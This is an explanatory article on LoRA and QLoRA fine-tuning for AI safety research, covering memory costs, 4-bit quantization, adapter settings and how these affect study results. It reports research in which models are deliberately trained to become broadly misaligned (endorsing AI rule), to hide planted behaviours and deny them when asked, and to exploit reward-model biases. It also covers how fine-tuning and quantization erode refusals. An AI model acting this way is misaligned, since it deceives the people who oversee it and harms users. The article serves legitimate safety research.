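# LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning of open models for safety studies on a single GPU

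## What are LoRA and QLoRA, and why do small safety groups use them?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train a large neural network further without changing its original weights. It trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which is often about one percent of the model's size or less. QLoRA also compresses the original weights, so that a model with tens of billions of them fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). Engineers developed both methods to make large language models cheaper to customise. Safety researchers with little hardware have since used them for more unusual purposes, such as making a model misbehave to study why it does.

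### Weights, fine-tuning and memory

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers that represents a piece of text and multiplies it by several large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The numbers in these tables, the weights, hold what the model has learned. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has four weight matrices in its attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and two or three in its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

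A developer first sets a model's weights by pretraining. The model predicts the next word-piece across a very large body of text, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions with answers. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change.

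The obstacle for a small group is memory. To produce text, a GPU holds little besides the model's weights. To train the model, it must also hold a gradient for each weight (the direction and size of the adjustment) and the optimizer's running averages for each weight, often at higher numerical precision than the weights themselves. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as producing text from the same model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion weights with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning occupied eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, the most they could get, while LoRA ran on one GB10, the chip inside a desktop machine.

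### The low-rank update

A layer whose weight matrix W has d rows and k columns turns an input x into Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all the updates made during training. Like W, ΔW has d × k free parameters.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that ΔW is much simpler than its size suggests. Earlier work had shown that pretrained models still learn new tasks well when training may move their weights only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. "Simple" has an exact meaning here, which is low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and any matrix of rank r, however large, factors into a tall thin matrix with r columns and a short wide one with r rows. Hu and colleagues therefore did not train ΔW and hope for a low rank. They imposed one, by writing the change as a product BA, where B has d rows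 and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. With a scaling constant in front, the new matrix is

W' = W + (alpha/r)BA

The researcher chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d and k, and the scaling factor alpha. Training updates only A and B and leaves W frozen. The layer still multiplies each input by W. It also multiplies the input by A, which reduces its k numbers to r, and then by B, which expands those r numbers to d. The layer adds the two results.

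LoRA divides by r so that researchers can change the rank without having to look for a new learning rate (the setting that controls how far the optimizer moves at each step). The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, and at the first step of training each receives, on average, the same update. Without the division, doubling the rank would therefore double the size of the early changes.

Before training, A is filled with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero, W' equals W, and training begins from the unchanged model. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change. With A random, B changes first, and changes to A begin to matter only as B grows. Thinking Machines point out that this acts as a built-in schedule in which the effective learning rate rises during the run. Full fine-tuning has no such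 schedule, so the two methods train slightly differently.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size for attention matrices in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-8 adapter, A and B each have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 weights, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. The optimizer keeps gradients and averages only for those 65,536 weights. LoRA also reduces computation, though by much less. For each position in the text, full fine-tuning multiplies through a matrix of this size three times: once to make the prediction, once to pass the error back to earlier layers, and once to work out the gradient for W. LoRA skips the gradient for W and adds a little work for A and B, which reduces the count from 50.3 million multiplications to 33.8 million, about two thirds as many.

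LoRA keeps all 16.8 million original weights in memory, because both the predictions and the error signal used to train the adapter pass through them. QLoRA, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced, reduces the memory needed by storing these frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 and training ordinary 16-bit adapters on top. For a model of 65 billion weights, the memory requirement fell from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which one professional GPU can supply.

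Hu and colleagues tested the low-rank idea on models up to GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, adapters with 4.7 million weights in total reached 73.4% accuracy and full fine-tuning 73.8%, a difference within the noise. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the adapters scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. Even a rank of one came close to a rank of 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect this to hold for every task. They gave the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining text, where retraining the whole model could well work better. These scores also measure only performance on the task in the training data, whereas a safety researcher mostly wants to know how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour outside that task.

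### One stored model, many adapters

After training, a researcher can merge the adapter into the model by replacing W with W + (alpha/r)BA, then discard the adapter. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Subtracting (alpha/r)BA reverses the merge and recovers W, up to rounding. Older adapter designs can't be merged because they add extra layers to the network. Hu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 21% and 30% from these designs on a mid-sized GPT-2 processing one short request at a time.

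The alternative is to keep the adapters separate. One copy of the original model then stays in memory with many adapters, and current serving software can run many variants in the same batch. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes, while storing one copy and a hundred small adapters would take about 354 gigabytes.

Safety studies benefit from this more than most, because one fine-tuned model is seldom enough to answer their questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the training data that produced it. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance, sports) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique, summarization) and trained one misaligned model on each of the twelve resulting datasets. They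 then tried to repair each model with good data from each of the twelve combinations, which took 144 more training runs for a single starting model. Few groups could afford that many runs with full fine-tuning, even on models of the size used here, 7 to 14 billion weights.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used rank-64 adapters to make 56 variants of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Adapters can be added together, so after training one to teach the behaviour, they froze it, trained another to keep the model from confessing, and summed the two. One of the behaviour adapters, *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, makes the model more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. Hugging Face lists its size as 3.31 GB, while the base model's 70 billion weights take about 140 GB at 16 bits each.

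### What the safety studies are about

Much of this research falls under three headings, and all of them concern what fine-tuning does to a model's conduct.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny. Drake and Eberstadt cite Betley's rates for such answers as roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, excluding incoherent answers from the denominator.

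*Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. A developer might want a model that can no longer explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen but still does well on an undergraduate biology exam. Researchers then check whether the knowledge is gone or is only missing from the model's answers to ordinary questions.

Studies of the *durability of refusals* test whether refusal training survives further fine-tuning. Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The researcher fine-tunes the finished model on other data, perhaps harmless recipes, and then makes the harmful request again. Drake and Eberstadt point to a growing body of work in which even seemingly benign data weakened such safeguards. A loss of refusals and emergent misalignment can occur separately, though they are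 easy to confuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stresses that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so that they can study it. The term comes from biology. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares the practice to giving mice a disease in the laboratory to learn how the disease works. One of the AuditBench models, for example, subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions and does not admit this when a user asks. Such models are useful for research because researchers know in advance what the flaw is. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which made the case for this research, proposed using them to find out which safety techniques detect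 or remove deception "when we know it exists".

People disagree about how much a planted flaw reveals about flaws that arise on their own. One commenter on that post argued that an experiment that spoon-feeds the bad behaviour to the model is not very informative. The post treats realism as a matter of degree, ranging from showing that a behaviour is possible to providing evidence of how likely it is. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly legible part of a model's internal representations, so the models in their suite may be easier to catch than one whose flaws developed more diffusely.

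All of this work depends on open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download. An adapter learns from an error signal passed through the model's frozen weights, so those weights must be on the machine that trains it. A company's hosted fine-tuning service can be enough for some purposes, but the customer cannot inspect the model's internal activations, and can repeat a run updating every weight only if the company offers that option. Open weights also let researchers share the models they train. Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit the known biases of the reward models used in its training, and had asked four teams to identify that objective. Anthropic then rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data so that outsiders could practise on something similar.

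### A cheaper route, or a different model?

Papers in this field often report the effects of "fine-tuning" when their experiments trained only adapters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) states openly that every run trains an adapter on a frozen Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Whether the distinction matters depends on how closely the results of adapter training match those of full fine-tuning.

There is decent evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well on the training task. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the adapters covered all layers and had enough capacity for the information in the data. Emergent-misalignment datasets contain several thousand short examples, which seems well within that range. However, equal loss does not guarantee that the two methods produce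 models that behave the same way.

Two models can fit the same examples equally well and still answer an unrelated question differently. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same 32-billion-weight model on the same insecure code using both methods. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of all sampled answers were misaligned, counting incoherent answers in the total; after full fine-tuning, the figure was 0.3%. Hu and colleagues had argued that LoRA should roughly converge to full fine-tuning as its rank increases, but Drake and Eberstadt conclude that full fine-tuning is not the high-rank limit of LoRA. They studied only one model family, and some of their results rest on a single training run. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to dismiss, and it raises the question of whether the adapters used in other studies of misalignment, unlearning or refusals produced different models from those that full fine-tuning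 would have produced.

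## How much memory do adapters and 4-bit weights save, and what does 4-bit precision cost?

Training an adapter instead of the whole model removes most of the memory needed beyond the weights themselves. Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights, and storing them in 4 bits shrinks it. For a model with 32 billion weights, the two steps together cut the memory needed from more than 500 GB to about 24 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each training step. Unlike adding an adapter, rounding to 4 bits changes the original weights, so QLoRA trains its adapter on a slightly different model from the one the developer released.

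### Where the memory goes

Most training mixes two precisions. The GPU multiplies with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), while the optimizer stores 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). The usual optimizer, Adam, stores two values called moments for every weight, a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square, which it uses to even out the step sizes. Full fine-tuning this way stores five numbers per weight.

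| Item | Bytes per weight | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's first moment, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's second moment, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The master copy is needed because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small updates. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, are about 0.00012 apart. An optimizer step of 0.00001 would round back to the old value, so the weight would never change. The optimizer therefore applies its steps to the 32-bit copy and rounds that copy to get the 16-bit weights.

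Qwen2.5-32B has 32.8 billion weights, which need 524 GB at 16 bytes each. This is consistent with Drake and Eberstadt's hardware. They needed eight 80 GB cards for full fine-tuning, but one desktop chip was enough for LoRA. Published totals vary with the set-up. Dettmers and colleagues give 780 GB for 65 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight, which is the table's total without the master copy.

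### The same count with an adapter

LoRA cuts the memory for each original weight from 16 bytes to 2, because a frozen weight needs no gradient, optimizer moments or master copy. Only the adapter's weights need the full 16 bytes.

Rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, add 83.9 million weights, about 1% of the model. A rank-r adapter has r weights for each input and each output of its matrix. In each layer, two attention matrices have 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs, two have 4096 inputs and 1024 outputs, and the three MLP matrices connect 4096 numbers with 14,336. The inputs and outputs add up to 81,920 per layer, and multiplying by 32 layers and by the rank of 32 gives the total.

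At 16 bytes each, the adapter weights need 1.3 GB. The frozen model takes another 16 GB, so the total is a little over 17 GB, compared with 128 GB for full fine-tuning. Some software stores the adapter in 32 bits without a second copy, which also takes 16 bytes per weight.

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, each larger, and the same calculation gives 268 million adapter weights at rank 32. These need 4.3 GB, and the frozen weights need 65.5 GB. By the same method, a rank-64 adapter on all seven matrices of Llama 3.3 70B should have 828 million weights, or 3.31 GB in 32-bit numbers. This matches the size Hugging Face lists for the AuditBench adapter described earlier, which supports the method.

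Nearly all the remaining memory holds frozen weights, so lowering the rank saves little. Going from rank 32 to rank 8 on the 8-billion-weight model frees 1 GB out of 17. Dettmers and colleagues reported that a small adapter for a 7-billion-weight model took up 26 MB, while the model took up 5,048 MB even in 4 bits. They concluded that researchers can put adapters on more matrices without using much more memory. Very high ranks do take much more memory. Thinking Machines count 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256, which would need about 11 GB.

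### How QLoRA stores a weight in 4 bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values. To quantize a matrix, the software splits it into small blocks and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that all the weights lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores the level's 4-bit index, along with each block's divisor. Multiplying the level by the divisor recovers an approximate weight.

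QLoRA's first innovation lies in where the 16 levels sit. Evenly spaced levels would be wasteful, because the weights of a trained network roughly follow a normal distribution: a great many lie near zero and few near the extremes. Dettmers and colleagues therefore placed the levels at quantiles of the normal distribution, the points that cut it into slices of equal probability, so that each level should receive about the same number of weights. They called the format 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. For a k-bit format, the basic formula for level i is

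q_i = ½ [Q(i/(2^k + 1)) + Q((i + 1)/(2^k + 1))]

where Q is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Each level is the midpoint between two neighbouring quantiles, and a final rescaling fits the set between −1 and 1. A symmetric set of 16 levels has no exact zero, which some entries require, so Dettmers and colleagues built the negative and positive halves separately and let them share one. The result has seven negative levels, zero, and eight positive levels. Near zero they lie 0.08 to 0.09 apart, and at the ends almost 0.3.

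The following table takes five weights from a block whose largest absolute value is 0.050.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.050 | Nearest NF4 level | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.62 | 0.563 | 0.0281 |
| −0.012 | −0.24 | −0.284 | −0.0142 |
| 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.0040 |
| 0.009 | 0.18 | 0.161 | 0.0080 |
| −0.050 | −1.00 | −1.000 | −0.0500 |

Two of the weights barely change, but −0.012 becomes nearly a fifth too large in magnitude. Blocks have to be small to limit the effect of outliers. If this block also contained a weight of 0.5, the constant would be ten times larger and three of these five weights would round to zero. QLoRA uses blocks of 64 weights.

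The placement of the levels affects prediction error. Dettmers and colleagues quantized models from four families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and measured their perplexity, a score for prediction error (lower is better). Average perplexity was 34.34 with evenly spaced 4-bit integers, 29.48 with the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats, and 27.41 with NF4.

Small blocks require many constants, which take up memory. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, an eighth on top of the 4 bits. Double quantization, the second innovation, compresses these constants. The software gathers them in groups of 256, subtracts their mean (they are all positive, so this centres them on zero) and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for the group. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB for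 a model of 65 billion weights.

The third part, paged optimizers, keeps a run from crashing when a batch with a long text briefly needs more memory than the GPU has. Paging moves Adam's moments to the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU fills up and brings them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues found no slowdown with a 65-billion-weight model at a batch size of 16. They published no detailed measurements because paging seldom happens, and they did not establish under what conditions it slows training.

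Quantization normally covers only the attention and MLP matrices. The token embedding table, the output matrix, and the small normalization weights between layers stay in 16 bits or more. In models with large vocabularies, the embedding table and output matrix take up a lot of memory. In Llama-3.1-8B they hold about 1.05 billion weights and take 2.1 GB, while the other 7 billion weights take only 3.6 GB in NF4. The frozen model therefore needs 5.7 GB, compared with 4 GB if every weight took half a byte. In Qwen2.5-32B, the 16-bit parts take 3.1 GB and the 4-bit parts 16.1 GB.

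Each time training reaches a layer, the software expands that layer's 4-bit weights to bfloat16, multiplies in that format, and discards the expanded copy. Gradients pass back to the adapter through weights expanded in the same way.

### What fits on one card

These are the totals at rank 32 on all seven matrices, before activations:

| Model and method | Memory | 24 GB card | 48 GB card | 80 GB card |
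|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 128 GB | no | no | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 17 GB | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QLoRA | 7 GB | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, full fine-tuning | 524 GB | no | no | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA | 70 GB | no | no | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QLoRA | 23.5 GB | too tight | yes | yes |

A 24 GB card can fine-tune a model of 8 billion weights without 4-bit weights. For a model of 32 billion weights, a 48 GB card is enough only if the weights are 4-bit. The setup marked "too tight" may still be workable. Dettmers and colleagues used paged optimizers to train a LLaMA model of 33 billion weights on a 24 GB card in under 12 hours. That older model had a vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces, so its 16-bit parts were about 2 GB smaller than Qwen's. Lowering the LoRA rank to 8 would save another 3 GB.

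Activations are the numbers that each layer computes from the text to make a prediction. Training has to keep many of them in memory, because the gradient for a matrix depends on the input that the matrix received. The memory they take grows with the number of tokens in a batch. LoRA and QLoRA save little of this memory, because the adapter's gradient depends on the same inputs and QLoRA still computes activations in 16 bits.

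Gradient checkpointing is the usual way to reduce activation memory. The software saves only the input to each layer and discards everything computed inside it. During the backward pass, it recomputes one layer at a time from the saved input. For Llama-3.1-8B, each word-piece requires saving 4096 2-byte numbers in each of 32 layers, or 262 kilobytes in total. A text of 2,048 word-pieces therefore takes about 0.5 GB. Without checkpointing it would take roughly ten to twenty times that, depending on the software, and a 24 GB card running 16-bit LoRA has less than 7 GB free. A less obvious addition to peak memory comes from the output scores. At every position, the model computes a score for each of the 128,256 word-pieces in its vocabulary, which takes another 1 GB for the same text in 32-bit numbers.

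Dettmers and colleagues measured the memory used by the gradients of the adapters' inputs in a 7-billion-weight model at a batch size of one. Checkpointing reduced it from 567 MB to 18 MB. This is a factor of about 32, the number of layers in the model, as one would expect if only one layer's gradients are in memory at a time.

### Computing time

The earlier example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix put LoRA's computation at about two thirds of full fine-tuning's, and the exact share depends on the rank. For a square matrix with N rows and N columns, Thinking Machines count 3N² multiplications for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA, a ratio of

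(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

With N = 4096, this gives 68% at rank 32 and 79% at rank 256. The count excludes comparisons between positions in attention, which become a large share of the computation in long texts.

Checkpointing reduces LoRA's compute advantage. Recomputing each layer adds about another N² of work for either method, so full fine-tuning goes from three units to four and LoRA from two to three. LoRA then needs roughly three quarters as much computation as full fine-tuning, up from about two thirds.

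QLoRA loses a little more speed because the GPU has to expand each matrix from 4 bits every time it uses it, which with checkpointing means three times per training step. The work of expanding a matrix depends on its size, not on the amount of text, so it takes up a smaller share of the time in large batches. Published timings show this slowdown less clearly. Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss of speed compared with full fine-tuning in 16 bits, but full fine-tuning also has more arithmetic to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found QLoRA slightly slower than 16-bit LoRA, but their figure included the initial conversion of the model to 4 bits.

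The difference hardly matters for most safety studies because their datasets are small. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model at 7.84 examples per second on a single A100, an 80 GB data-centre card. At that speed, one pass over the 6,000 examples in the original insecure-code dataset would take about 13 minutes if they were of similar length.

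### Does 4-bit training teach the same thing?

The first evidence on how QLoRA affects ability came from its inventors. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion weights and found matching scores. On a set of instruction-following tasks, a 3-billion-weight T5 model scored 55.3 after QLoRA, 55.4 after 16-bit LoRA, and 54.9 in their own full fine-tuning run. Larger models were too big to fully fine-tune on one server, so from 7 to 65 billion weights they compared QLoRA only with 16-bit LoRA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, QLoRA averaged 53.1% and 16-bit LoRA 53.0%. Individual pairs of runs differed by up to 1.4 points, with neither method consistently ahead.

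This was enough to make QLoRA a standard tool. Later studies looked at refusals, and their results are less reassuring.

Converting a chat model to 4 bits can change how often it refuses requests, even before any training. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on harmless prompts, where every refusal is a mistake. Qwen2.5-3B refused 26.0% of plain harmless requests in 16 bits and 6.4 points fewer in 4 bits, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.083 after correction for multiple tests). Llama-3.2-3B barely changed on those requests. On harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Llama-3.2-3B refused 5.7 points more often in 4 bits, and Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points less often. The study's measure of general capability did not support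 the explanation that quantized models lose refusals because they become weaker overall.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Q-resafe* when they applied AWQ, a 4-bit format meant for running models rather than training them, to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They attacked the model by varying how it sampled its answers. Depending on the sampling setting, the 16-bit model complied with 18% to 30% of harmful requests and the 4-bit model with 30% to 42%. At the same setting, the 4-bit model's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points higher. The paper's main table compares the 42% with 0.3%, the rate for the original model without the attack, which makes quantization look far more damaging than the matched figures do.

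After QLoRA training on harmless conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 42.3% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that QLoRA damages safety more than any other quantization method they tested, but this rise combines the effects of fine-tuning and low precision, and fine-tuning on harmless data is known to weaken refusals by itself. Comparing the same training at different precisions is more informative. The model complied with 41.7% of harmful requests at 8 bits, where rounding errors are much smaller, 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2 bits. Across two models and three training datasets, going from 8 bits to 4 always increased compliance, by between 0.6 and 6.7 percentage points. In their data, 4-bit precision seems to weaken safety, but the effect is small compared with that of fine-tuning.

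Zhang and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit adapters trained on the same harmful data. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights on 390 dangerous questions with compliant answers, using rank-16 adapters, and then asked each model 1,900 other unsafe questions. Three classifier models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. Their vote matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers.

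| Model | Before | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 74% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 78% | 76% |
| GLM-4-9B | 25% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 9% | 11% |
| Average | 29% | 59% | 55% |

Here the 4-bit runs did less damage in three of the four models, the opposite of the trend in the Q-resafe data. The choice of 1,900 questions would account for only 2 or 3 points of the 11-point gap for GLM-4. The rest could still be due to chance in training, since there is only one figure per combination and no measure of how much repeated runs would differ. With a second training set of 100 examples, the averages were nearly equal, at 48% for LoRA and 47% for QLoRA.

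Quantizing a model to 4 bits seems to change its refusal rate by a few percentage points, and occasionally by ten or more, in a direction that nobody can yet predict from the model or the method. If harmful training data raises a model's unsafe answers from 29% to more than 50%, the conclusion does not depend on precision. But a QLoRA study that reports a five-point drop in refusals relative to the released 16-bit model may have measured mostly the effect of quantization, so its baseline needs to be the quantized model before fine-tuning.

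None of these figures measure emergent misalignment, and they can't be assumed to apply to it. Emergent misalignment rates are often only a few percent. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, found 3.4% after LoRA. A shift too small to notice in a refusal study could therefore double the rate or reduce it to zero.

### Merging a QLoRA adapter

The last cost of 4-bit weights arises after training, and it is easy to miss. Call the original 16-bit matrix W and the version recovered from 4 bits W + E, where E is the rounding error. QLoRA trains the adapter on W + E, so the model that comes out of training is

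W + E + (alpha/r)BA

The natural way to merge the adapter is to add it to the released 16-bit weights, which gives W + (alpha/r)BA. The merged model differs from the trained one by the quantization error E in every quantized matrix, so its behaviour is unmeasured unless the researcher tests it separately.

The weight of −0.012 from the earlier block becomes −0.0142 in 4-bit form. If the adapter adds 0.0010, the weight is −0.0132 in the trained model, but −0.0110 after the adapter is merged into the original weights. The rounding error is more than twice as large as the adapter's change. This may not be unusual. By a rough calculation, the typical NF4 error is about a tenth of the weights' typical size for normally distributed weights in blocks of 64, and a light fine-tuning run can change a matrix by less than that.

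The merged model is not necessarily worse. W is the more accurate matrix, and rounding errors scattered at random over millions of weights partly cancel out, whereas the adapter's changes are concentrated in a few directions. But the adapter may have learned to compensate for some of E, and after merging it would be correcting an error that is no longer there. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger, so the merged model needs its own test. The same uncertainty affects the results of Zhang and colleagues. They merged every adapter before testing, and if they merged the QLoRA adapters into the 16-bit weights, part of the difference between the LoRA and QLoRA columns could come from the merge.

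Merging the adapter and then compressing the model to 4 bits again is riskier. Dividing the trained value of −0.0132 by the block's constant of 0.050 gives −0.264. The nearest NF4 level is still −0.284, so the weight returns to −0.0142 and loses the adapter's change. For the same reason, 4-bit compression can undo the small weight changes that unlearning makes.

Researchers can avoid the mismatch in two ways. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko ran their finished adapter on the same 4-bit model without merging it, which kept the frozen weights identical to those used in training. A researcher who wants a single merged model can instead expand the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, add the adapter, and save the sum without compressing it again. The file is as large as the original model's, and apart from 16-bit rounding it contains the model that training produced.

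## Which rank, target modules and learning rate should a study use?

Adapters use so little memory that a researcher can usually choose their settings by how well the model learns. For supervised training on a few thousand examples, the evidence favours adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, a learning rate about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and batches of roughly 32 examples. At this scale, any rank from about 8 upwards reaches much the same loss. The learning rate matters far more than the rank, and a poorly chosen one can make a good method look worse than it is.

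### The main experiments and their reproductions

Much of this advice comes from Thinking Machines, who compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA and full fine-tuning need different learning rates, so comparing them at a single rate favours one. They therefore tried a range of learning rates in every condition and compared the best results. They trained the models for one pass over Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with answers, or over part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning problems. They measured loss, which gives cleaner curves than grading sampled answers.

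Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result. The company sells LoRA training through a service called Tinker, which it announced a few days after publishing the study, as Kellogg noted in *ThinkyMachines* (2025). Reproductions by other people are therefore worth having, and the most useful one for safety researchers is mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository. It used 6,400 examples, almost the size of the original insecure-code dataset, to train Qwen3-4B for 200 steps of 32 examples each. These were the results at the best learning rate for each set-up:

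| Set-up | Best learning rate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000025 | 1.8457 |
| Rank 256, all matrices | 0.00025 | 1.8457 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 0.00022 | 1.8473 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 0.00012 | 1.8489 |
| Rank 256, MLP only | 0.00030 | 1.8491 |
| Rank 256, attention only | 0.00035 | 1.8548 |

The table is better evidence that all six losses are close than that they fall in this exact order, because the test set had only 100 examples and the set-up with the lowest loss changed during training. The same limits apply to the match between full fine-tuning and rank 256.

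### How much rank a dataset needs

In experiments by Thinking Machines, the loss under full fine-tuning fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. High-rank adapters followed the same line. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind first. They kept learning after that, but less efficiently, which Thinking Machines interprets as the adapter running out of capacity.

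A rough calculation shows when this should happen. Language models usually have a loss of about one bit (0.69 nats) per token (word-piece) on their training text. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to memorise it, so a dataset contains at most about one bit per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that neural networks can store about two bits per weight.

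If each answer in a typical safety dataset of 6,000 examples has 300 tokens, the answers total 1.8 million tokens and contain at most about 1.8 million bits. At two bits per weight, an adapter could store that in 0.9 million weights. A rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 2.6 million weights, enough for 5.2 million bits. A rank-32 adapter could store 168 million bits, more than ninety times what the dataset contains. If the answers were 1,000 tokens long, rank 1 would fall slightly short and rank 2 would be enough.

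Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, in the Tinker documentation, more cautiously says that the adapter should have at least as many weights as the training answers have tokens. Rank 1 still meets this rule in the 300-token example. A rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would reach the limit at about 84 million answer tokens, or 280,000 examples of that length.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw this limit in practice when it trained a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, so the dataset contained about 30 million bits. At the adapter sizes calculated for Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 could store 21 million bits and rank 8 could store 42 million, so the cutoff would also fall between ranks 4 and 8. The agreement may be partly luck, since an adapter's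 size depends on the model.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The two bits per weight figure comes from very long training on artificial datasets, and it describes how much a network can eventually store, not how quickly it learns. The one bit per token figure applies to complete memorisation, and learning a general pattern should take less. Thinking Machines considers it an open question how much capacity real supervised tasks require. For a safety dataset at rank 32, however, the margin is wide enough that a tenfold error would not matter.

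A more serious problem is that an adapter's capacity determines whether it can fit the training examples, but not how the model will behave on other questions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which trains models against a lie detector, uses rank 256 throughout on the grounds that adapters this large should be representative of full fine-tuning. This reasoning relies on LoRA's assumption that low-rank matrices can approximate the weight changes made in fine-tuning, but the paper concedes that the two methods may still take different paths through training. Drake and Eberstadt's tenfold gap in misalignment rates suggests that such differences matter, and raising the rank does not remove them.

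### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues originally advised putting adapters only on the attention matrices, and many later papers did so, but Thinking Machines found this to be a poor choice. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 (0.25 billion weights) learned worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128 (0.24 billion). Attention-only adapters therefore don't do worse because they have fewer weights, and raising their rank doesn't fix the problem. They also did worse on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning.

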